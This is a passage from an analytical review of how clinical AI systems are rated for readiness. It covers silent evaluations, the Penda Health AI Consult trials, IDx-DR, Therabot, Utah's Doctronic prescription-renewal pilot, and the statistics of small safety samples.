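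In *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data*, Naseri Jahfari, Tax and colleagues (2022) found that none of 55 studies on wearable heart monitors had reached level 6. Almost half had used only public benchmark data, and just five had recorded people during daily life, the main purpose of such devices. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* covers 239 studies of AI for brain implants. About 86% were at levels 2 to 4 and the rest at levels 5 and 6. The typical human study had 20 patients. Most of the 64 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI in lung cancer metastasis imaging* were also at level 5 or below.

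The agreement between reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviews of related topics often include the same studies. Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, compared 34 systematic reviews. Among the 33 on predicting outcomes or giving early warning, 18% of the references to original studies were duplicates.

Żerdziński and colleagues also graded evidence and implementation separately, each from 0 to 3. No review contained evidence of a system in routine use, and 29 of the 34 had an implementation grade of 0, the grade for research done only on a computer. Separate grades are useful because a model can have good evidence from several hospitals without being connected to any of them.

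### Why one paper put children's AI at level 7

In sharp contrast, *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU* (Choudhury and Urena, 2022) placed most published systems for intensive care of newborns and children at level 7, which it described as "near-implementation readiness".

The studies were probably less advanced than that. Choudhury and Urena also write that all the experiments took place retrospectively or in controlled settings, and that most of the systems did not qualify for implementation. Ratings that high would also have put children's intensive care far ahead of adult intensive care in 2022. The eight studies in Choudhury and Urena's table used research databases or hospital records, and only one compared the model with clinicians. On the scale of Fleuren and colleagues, most would probably be at levels 3 and 4, and any that tested a model on another hospital's patients would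 be at level 5.

Choudhury and Urena used the generic definitions, in which level 7 is a prototype demonstration in an operational environment. They do not explain how they scored the papers or how many they scored. They may have counted data from a working hospital as an operational environment. But a model that analyses last year's records on a researcher's computer is not operating in the hospital, so it would not reach level 7 under NASA's definition either.

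A later review of similar research supports this explanation. *Machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes of hospitalised children* (Nkhono, van Lieshout and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels of Fleuren and colleagues to 26 studies from low- and middle-income countries and put 81% of them at levels 3 and 4. The comparison is indirect because the countries differ and many of the children were not in intensive care, but Nkhono and colleagues considered the levels comparable to those in high-income countries.

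Some AI for children had reached randomised trials, which would put it at level 8 on the clinical scale. Choudhury and Urena cite trials of automated insulin advice for young people with diabetes and of smart glasses for autistic children. But these trials were not about intensive care, and a few trials would not put most of the published systems at level 7. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how to interpret the levels.

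Reviewers who explain their definitions disagree as well. The table compares three versions of the scale, and some placements are approximate because the definitions do not cover every case.

| Evidence for a model | Fleuren and colleagues | Neonatal review | Brain stimulation review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good score on separate records from the same hospital | 3–4 | 5 | 4 |
| Live running with the output hidden from staff | 6 | Between 5 and 6 | 5 |
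| A pilot in which clinicians see the output | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Routine use in one hospital | 9 | 9 | 8 |

None of the four neonatal studies at level 5 tested its model on a fully external group of patients, so they would probably all drop to levels 3 and 4 under the definitions of Fleuren and colleagues. In *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a demonstration in a simulated operating room can earn level 6 or 7, although no surgeon has used the system on a patient.

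Teams that adopt the same version of the scale still apply it differently. Naseri Jahfari and colleagues went back to treating levels 3 and 4 as separate, scored studies that used only benchmark data no higher than level 3, and accepted any independently collected dataset as realistic enough for level 5. They explain these choices, so a reader can convert their scores.

*Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) assigns level 6 to a study in which researchers watched clinicians try out a system. Fleuren and colleagues reserve level 6 for tests in which staff see none of the system's output. Kerimoğlu and colleagues may have withheld level 7 because the live test happened only once. That would be reasonable, but the definition makes no exception for single tests.

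Two people usually score each paper and settle their differences by discussion. This catches slips, but it does not show how often another team would choose the same level. *Artificial intelligence for Traditional Chinese Medicine classic formula development* addresses this problem more directly than most reviews, stating that its levels were set by consensus and that agreement between raters was not measured. As in engineering, some of the disagreement comes from vague definitions. Scoring is also harder because reviewers usually see only the published paper, and a third of the recent intensive care papers did not describe their methods clearly.

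### Systems that the counts miss

Counting papers does not show how many systems have reached each level, because a model with ten papers is counted ten times and a product with none is left out. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI products, which found that fewer than 2% had detailed scientific publications on their safety and efficacy. This finding casts doubt on Fleuren and colleagues' expectation that developers would publish models they had designed and tested well. Hospitals could therefore use many products every day without producing a single study at level 9.

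Each review's scope excludes other systems. One trial randomised groups of patients to test a model that monitors nurses' records in real time for signs of deterioration, much as the ward-alarm model would. Berkhout and colleagues report that the model reduced the risk of deterioration, but they could not count it because it was not confined to intensive care.

Language models had also reached clinical work outside intensive care. Digital scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, which a clinician checks before they enter the record. Kerimoğlu and colleagues found 16 studies of scribes in a search up to February 2025. Three were pilots in live clinical use, at level 7. In one, clinicians who used the commercial scribe Abridge had about seven times the odds of reporting that documentation was easy. This evidence comes from staff surveys, and none of the 16 studies included the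 patients' point of view. Abridge is at level 7 because the study was a pilot, so its level does not show how widely hospitals were using it.

It would be a mistake to read the 2% of intensive care studies above level 5 as a success rate. Berkhout and colleagues did not follow individual models from one level to the next, and in a growing field the delay between prototype and trial makes progress look slower than it is. Researchers published 92 studies at levels 3 and 4 in 2019 and 274 in 2023. Suppose that one prototype in 20 reaches a clinical study, and that this takes four years. The prototypes of 2019 would then lead to about five clinical studies in 2023:

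92 × 0.05 ≈ 5, and 5 / 274 ≈ 2%.

Comparing clinical studies with prototypes from the same year would give a rate of 2% when the true rate was 5%. Both assumptions are invented, and some of the growth may come from the newer review's broader search terms. But the share above level 5 can be low even if the rate of eventual success is considerably higher.

None of these reviews tests whether a higher level means more benefit for patients. Seven of the ten level 8 studies in the 2021 review reported significant improvements, including two of a sepsis warning system called InSight that reported fewer deaths. All ten have the same level, but only five were randomised. One of the others had three patients, and two gave no information about outcomes. Successful trials are also easier to publish, so seven out of ten is probably too favourable.

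These data don't allow a direct comparison of patient benefit between levels, such as 4 and 8, because researchers don't measure a model's effect on patients until clinicians use it. Researchers could instead follow every model that reaches a trial and check whether those that first passed external validation and a silent test helped patients more often than those that skipped these steps. They would need to register the models in advance, because models that fail may never appear in a journal.

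## Testing a learned system with human participants

Most published clinical models never reach the point where anyone acts on their outputs. When one does, a readiness test has to account for how people react to the system, since the same output can lead to different care on different shifts. The test can also harm people. An engineer can accept a broken spacecraft part as an ordinary test result, but a hospital cannot accept an injured patient as one.

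Choudhury and Urena point out that clinicians are accountable both for following bad advice from a model and for departing from standard practice. A cautious clinician may therefore follow the model only when it agrees with them, in which case the model doesn't change their decisions, however accurate it is.

### Consent, ethics review and stopping rules

NASA's nine levels don't require consent, ethics review or a stopping rule, since they were written for hardware. In medical research, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, requires an ethics committee to approve a study's protocol before the study begins. Participants must also give informed consent, and doctors must reconsider the study if the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits.

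An ethics committee can judge an AI study only if the protocol describes what the system will do. Under the SPIRIT-AI guideline for trial protocols, researchers should describe the planned system, the workflow around it and how inputs and outputs will be handled, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. For the ward-alarm model, the description would include what nurses should do when a reading is missing.

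Staff who use the system are participants, just as patients are. DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early live studies, counts users as participants because researchers collect data about them and their experience can affect the results, a decision its expert group reached after long debate (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). A nurse may reasonably want to know, before agreeing to take part, whether her manager will see how many alarms she ignored.

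Two studies of AI Consult show how much consent procedures can vary. The tool uses a language model to check clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers research on patients' records and follow-up calls. The ethics committee required no further consent because Penda was introducing the tool anyway. About 22% of eligible visits were excluded because the patient had not agreed to the form. But the form governed the use of data, so a patient who refused could presumably still see a clinician who was using AI Consult.

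Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) obtained written consent from both patients and clinicians for the later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians during consultations, and 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients declined. The Kenyan device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit, which left outside approval to the ethics committee, the county authorities and the national research commission. A readiness gate that required only a regulator's approval could not have been applied to this product.

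A stopping rule should specify which event halts a study and who can halt it. In the Kenyan trial, researchers had to report serious adverse events within 48 hours to an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early on evidence of benefit or failure, because clinicians made the final decisions. A hospital testing the ward model could set a more specific rule, such as pausing the study after any death in which a nurse delayed treatment because no alarm had sounded.

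### Four steps from stored records to a trial

Each step exposes more people than the last, so a team should complete the safer tests first.

| Step | Who is exposed | What the team can learn | What remains unknown | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Nobody's care changes, but patients' privacy is at stake | Accuracy on past patients, overall and by group | Whether live data differ, and how staff respond | Accuracy below a preset limit, or failure in an important group |
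| Silent evaluation | Care should not change, but the system reads current patients' data | Accuracy, speed and data faults in live conditions | How staff respond, and whether the output helps patients | A fall in accuracy that the team cannot explain and repair |
| Small live study | A few staff and their patients, under close oversight | Usability, workload, common errors and obvious harms | The size of any benefit, and rare harms | A serious harm linked to the system, or staff who ignore or misread its outputs |
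| Comparative trial | Often thousands of patients, some treated without the system | Its average effect compared with usual care | Very rare harms, long-term effects, and results at other sites | Harm above a preset limit, or too little benefit to justify the risks and cost |

*The Clinical Practice Integration of Artificial Intelligence (CPI-AI) framework* (2024) proposes a similar sequence for orthopaedics, adapted from a framework for introducing new operations. Its example is a model that uses X-rays to predict which broken collarbones will fail to heal without surgery. At stage 0, clinicians, patients and engineers discuss the idea. Developers build the model at stage 1 and test it on other hospitals' images at stage 2a. Stage 2b begins with "silent reading", after which surgeons use the model in the fracture clinic. Stage 3 is normally a randomised trial at several hospitals, and stage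 4 is routine use with continued monitoring.

The framework has criteria for moving between stages, and a project can move back when a test reveals a problem. But stage 2b includes both the last test in which the model cannot affect a patient and the first in which it can, so an ethics committee cannot tell from the stage alone whether patients are exposed. A hospital using the framework as a gate should add a separate decision between those two tests.

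### Silent evaluation

A silent evaluation can expose faults that a retrospective test misses. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model for babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. It was meant to spare the other babies invasive tests.

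The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images set aside from the original data. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to an unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A research team then ran the model on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020 and hid the results from the doctors. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney obstructed at the chosen threshold.

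The main cause of the low AUROC was the format of the image files. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team had first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

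By then the team had used the silent data to repair the model, so those data could no longer provide an independent test. The researchers retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent evaluation, in which the AUROC was 0.91. The model caught 97% of obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. With 75 obstructed and 636 unobstructed kidneys in the data, this means about 73 correct warnings and 293 false ones:

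73 / (73 + 293) ≈ 20%.

Only one warning in five was correct, which may be acceptable if a warning leads to another scan but not if it leads to an operation. The 711 kidney images came from only 202 children, so the results are less certain than they would be if each image came from a different child.

The second evaluation would support level 6 on Fleuren and colleagues' scale. It would support level 5 at most under NASA's rule for parts tested in isolation, because no doctor responded to the predictions.

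Testing in another hospital might not have revealed the file problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for evaluating AI locally. McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, which is developing guidance for silent evaluations. She wants these evaluations to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that they currently receive less attention than either algorithm development or formal clinical studies.

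Withholding a system's outputs can also put participants at risk. At Penda, AI Consult ran silently for the clinicians in the comparison group. It raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see about a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the patient died. The review concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them.

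A team need not show every output from the start, because a review of deaths can identify the alerts that could have helped, but not the false alarms that could have harmed other patients. The protocol should still specify in advance whether an independent clinician will check the most serious alerts, and when the clinician may intervene.

### What people do with a correct answer

A silent evaluation cannot show whether people will use a good output well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. For each scenario, they had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

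The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they normally would. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

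People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Problems in the conversations may explain this. Users often left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the user did not always include it in the final answer. Two users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

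The researchers also tried replacing the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones and did not predict where people would fail, so a team cannot assume that simulated conversations adequately replace a test with people.

The participants were imagining an illness, so they may have described it differently than someone in real pain would. The three models are also old now, and newer ones may ask better questions. The study therefore doesn't give the current error rate of medical chatbots. Its more lasting result is that a model's score alone can be a very poor estimate of how well a person does when using the model.

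The study resembles a NASA level 6 test, because real users worked with a complete system in simulated conditions. However, NASA expects test results at that level to agree with predictions. A developer who predicted about 95% from the models' own scores would have overestimated the result by 60 percentage points. The models could keep level 4 for answering written scenarios by themselves, but the study would not support level 6 for advising the public. On the clinical scale, it would not take them above levels 3 and 4, because it used no patient data.

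A test like this costs much less than a clinical trial and puts no patient at risk. It fills a gap in the four-step sequence by letting a team learn how people respond to the system before their decisions affect anyone's care. For the ward model, nurses could work through a simulated night shift during the silent evaluation.

A second opinion can protect real patients when a learned system is tested in their care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. The workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics evaluated and treated the same patients, and compared the assisted and unassisted plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a check independent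 of the physicians' opinions.

Each patient has both an assisted and an unassisted plan, so differences between patients cannot explain a difference between the plans. But the physicians' treatment makes it hard to measure how the model alone would have affected patients' health. The design falls between levels 6 and 7 on the clinical scale, because staff see the output but a physician still treats the patient. Outside a study, many clinics could not afford the physician it requires for every patient.

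### The first live study

The DECIDE-AI checklist covers the stage when a system first influences real care. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. It focuses on clinical usefulness at small scale, safety, human factors and preparation for a larger trial. Human factors include how easily people can use the system and how their performance changes with practice.

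The guideline does not require a comparison group, because a small study is unlikely to measure benefit reliably. It also allows a team to modify the system during the study, if the team does so safely and reports the change. Such changes make sense early on, when the aim is to find problems. In a later comparative trial, an unplanned change would make it unclear which version had produced the result.

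DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so it can't act as a gate by itself. A team that never studied how users learn can satisfy the item on user learning by reporting that it didn't and explaining why. The checklist also has no items on users' trust or on whether they can interpret the outputs, because the experts consulted found no accepted way to measure either. To use DECIDE-AI as part of a gate, a hospital would need to set its own limits on harm, workload and ignored alerts.

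Penda tested AI Consult in an early live phase at its clinics, which rely mostly on clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool reads the notes as a clinician types them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but can overrule it.

In 2024, Penda began with a simpler version that gave advice only when a clinician requested it. Staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough information. This result excludes only rates of unsafe advice above about 3%, by the 3/n rule. The review was a reasonable basis for a closely monitored rollout, but not for concluding that the tool was safe.

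Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the automatic version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The first month was an induction period, while the company kept changing the tool. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as when the tool ran silently for other clinicians. Staff watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts often arrived too late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Testing before the rollout had not revealed this problem.

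An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the induction period. AI Consult had raised several red alerts, its most serious kind, recommending oxygen and another breathing assessment, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. The tool did not yet record acknowledgements, and red alerts were not reliably visible. Under a strict gate, the visibility problem alone would have kept the tool in silent mode until engineers fixed it.

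Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. Among clinicians with access, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. In the other group, where the tool ran without showing its alerts, the share stayed at about 40%.

Korom and colleagues measured AI Consult's effect on care by having 108 doctors review 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had used it. The table shows the results after the induction period. The error rates for diagnosis and treatment are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

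| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Approximate change in the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% to 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% to 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% to 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% to 49% |

These reductions are substantial, but the doctors judged notes rather than examining patients. AI Consult also led clinicians to write longer notes, and a fuller record can make the same care look better. Pairs of doctors agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying language model, funded the study and helped with the analysis.

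The comparison also tested coaching along with the software, because only clinicians with AI Consult received feedback on how they handled its alerts. During the induction period, before the active coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and could easily have been due to chance. The coaching may have been essential, although Penda was improving the software at the same time. *Artificial intelligence and computational prediction models for risk stratification* describes a similar difficulty in bowel cancer care, where researchers could not separate a model's effect from the other changes introduced with it.

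Patients reported no clear difference in their health. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. Whether patients went elsewhere was a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to go to another provider than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

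The study supports level 7 on the clinical scale, since staff used the tool in ordinary care and the researchers examined its safety and usability. It also compared patients' outcomes, but had too little follow-up data to support level 8 convincingly. The study also supports level 7 on NASA's scale, because it demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment. Both ratings apply to the tool together with the clinicians, training and coaching.

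### Testing whether patients benefit

The later trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They excluded people who needed emergency treatment and those who could not consent, so the trial provides little evidence about some of the patients whom an error could harm most.

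The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
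| Death or admission to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the result was compatible with no benefit (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Before adjustment, the odds were higher with AI Consult, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI Consult group. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

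The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious for a tool that clinicians could ignore. Detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

Clinicians who had learned from AI Consult may also have reduced the difference between the groups. In the first study, clinicians with access to it gradually made fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared. Many clinicians from that study probably took part in the second trial, and some who had learned from the tool may have been in its control group.

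Reviewers found no serious harm caused by AI Consult. If none of the 4,693 patients in that group suffered such harm, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a rate at that limit would mean about 250 serious harms a year. The true limit is somewhat higher because patients of the same clinician are not independent.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about a fifth of cases, and the panel thought their decision to follow or depart from it was justified in 28% of cases. The presence of a clinician is therefore weak evidence that an alert will be handled correctly, which matters more when a hospital is considering reducing supervision.

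The trial puts AI Consult at level 8 on Fleuren and colleagues' scale, although it did not show that patients benefited. Without a regulator's approval, the tool would not reach level 8 on the US Army's scale for high-risk devices. If Penda had required the planned halving of treatment failure for deployment, the tool would have failed the gate.

Whether the trial counted as a success depended largely on the choice of main outcome. The panel found better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans with AI Consult, so the trial would have succeeded if the researchers had chosen the quality of the records as its main outcome. Han, Acosta and colleagues reported in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials had positive main results, but that count also depends on which outcomes the researchers chose. A committee that uses such a trial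 as evidence for deployment should first check whether its main outcome measures a benefit to patients or only a change in what clinicians do.

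## Removing human supervision

Every patient treated in the AI Consult studies had a clinician who could overrule the software. Technology readiness levels measure how mature a tool is, not how independently it operates, so the tool's level would not show how patients would fare without those clinicians.

Suppose the ward-alarm model has reached level 9 with nurses checking its warnings. It raises 20 warnings a day, of which four are correct. The nurses dismiss 15 of the 16 false ones and pass the other five warnings to the emergency team, so 80% of the team's calls are justified. If the model pages the team directly, the team gets 20 calls a day, and only 20% are justified. Removing the nurses has changed the configuration, even though the model is the same.

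If the hospital stored every warning with the nurse's decision during supervision, it could calculate the 20% before removing anyone. But it could not predict how the team would respond to the next call after 15 wasted trips. It also would not know who would notice the patients the model misses once the nurses stop checking. Under supervision, a nurse who comes to check one warning may see that the patient in the next bed looks ill.

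A system can also reach a high level without supervision. Terrain relative navigation reached level 9 this way because radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, too long for anyone to have intervened during the landing. Its engineers had let it steer a vehicle from level 7 onwards. A readiness level can therefore support unsupervised use only if the tests behind it were also unsupervised.

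Four cases show different ways of handling the removal of human supervision. IDx-DR detects eye disease caused by diabetes, Therabot is a therapy chatbot, and Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions in Utah. The fourth case is California's permits for driverless cars.

| Case | Stages | Threshold for working alone | Who decides | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Tests on stored images, then a trial without supervision | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, set in advance | The FDA | The FDA can order a recall if serious harm is likely |
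| Therabot | A randomised trial with staff monitoring | None yet | The researchers, with an ethics committee's approval | The researchers or the committee can stop the study |
| Doctronic | Doctors review renewals before issue, then afterwards, then by sample | Numbers of patients, plus benchmarks without pass marks | Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | The state or the company can end the agreement at any time |
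| Driverless cars | Testing with a driver, testing without one, then deployment | Mainly the manufacturer's certification and safety evidence | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and a second agency for passenger services | The department can suspend or revoke each permit |

### IDx-DR: tested alone before approval

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the IDx-DR software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the images. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, and it is now sold as LumineticsCore.

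*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The people who photographed the participants' eyes had no experience of retinal imaging and received four hours of training. A specialist reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. The main analysis covered the 819 participants with complete results.

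The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After correction for the trial's deliberate recruitment of higher-risk patients, sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) was 87.2% and specificity (the share of the others cleared) was 90.7%. Both exceeded their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. An earlier version detected 96.8% of cases on a public set of stored images. The trial's stricter reference standard may explain part of the drop, but a team that relied on the earlier score would have overestimated how well the software would perform in the trial.

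Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. This share should be lower in ordinary practice, where fewer patients have it. The FDA accepted some missed cases because the system also reaches people who might otherwise not get an eye examination.

The trial tested the system as the company wanted to sell it, with the software, a particular camera and a briefly trained operator, but no doctor. The results therefore support unsupervised use only within the authorised scope, which originally covered adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. That authorisation would not have supported unsupervised screening of children.

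### Therabot: good results with a safety net

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested the chatbot Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They assigned 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved substantially more in the Therabot group. The waiting-list group received no treatment during the study, so attention and the expectation of getting better may explain some of the difference.

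Staff read the conversations after Therabot had sent its replies, so its use was technically unsupervised, but staff could still limit the harm. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice, or about one correction for every eight people assigned to the chatbot.

Therabot would be at level 8 on the scale of Fleuren and colleagues, but only together with its monitors. The trial cannot show what would have happened in those 28 cases if nobody had stepped in, and Heinz himself said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Before removing the monitors, researchers would need a threshold, such as a maximum rate of missed suicidal messages, and a way to test whether Therabot meets it without endangering anyone. They could start by checking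 whether an automatic alert would have flagged the same 15 people, though 15 people are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

### Utah: a gradual withdrawal

Doctronic's AI handles requests to renew about 190 medicines for a $4 fee, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waived some state rules so the company could test the service. The AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and either approves the renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

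The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after the fact. After that, they review a monthly sample of 5–10%. Supervision in the strict sense therefore ends after the 250th patient, because a later review cannot stop the patient from receiving the medicine.

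Accounts of these numbers differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a Politico report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic also describes a separate count for each group of medicines. The signed agreement counts patients overall, though the Office can amend the plan in writing. The list of medicines has at least nine classes, so a total of 250 patients would average at most about 28 cases per class if each patient renewed one medicine. Accounts also differ on the second stage, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes as a 10% sample rather than a review of every case.

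Reaching 250 is not enough by itself, because the state also requires "consistent safety" in one phase before the next begins, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for any of them. The Office therefore has to judge whether the results are good enough, and Doctronic cannot know in advance what result would keep doctors in place.

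The evidence before launch came from a different task. Doctronic's proposal cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Deciding how to treat a new sore throat is quite different from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart medicine for another 90 days.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The company often cites the higher figure, but it is a generous measure. If each doctor independently had a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a bad renewal, the chance that at least one would accept it is

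1 − 0.8² = 36%.

Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests in data up to September. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If they reviewed only completed renewals, that is more than 2% of them. The company reports no adverse events, and the doctors' objections do not prove that anyone was injured, but they do raise a safety concern.

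The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after its January 2026 launch. The company said in July that it expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Nonalgorithmic's November account does not mention the second phase starting. If the 250-per-class rule applies and only completed renewals count, at most two classes could have reached 250 by September.

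The Office can cancel the pilot at any time for any reason, but critics cannot force it to. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension. The department refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and the board's role is only advisory. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, the state has made smaller changes, such as removing one drug from the list and starting an outside evaluation. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures.

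In October 2026, Utah also authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

### How much 250 clean cases can prove

Even a perfect first phase in Utah would have left considerable uncertainty. The 3/n rule comes from the chance of seeing no serious errors in n independent cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if p is the true error rate. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

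(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If 250 cases contain no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, a service would make 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true rate could be much lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that. A single serious error would raise the limit, because the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7.

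| Cases reviewed | Limit with no serious errors | Limit with one serious error | Limit with none found, if reviewers catch only half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.2% |

The formula also assumes that the reviewed cases resemble later ones. The first people to use an online renewal service may be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms than those who come later. The mix of medicines could change too. A class of drugs with only 28 clean cases has a limit of about 10%, even if the overall limit is 1.2%.

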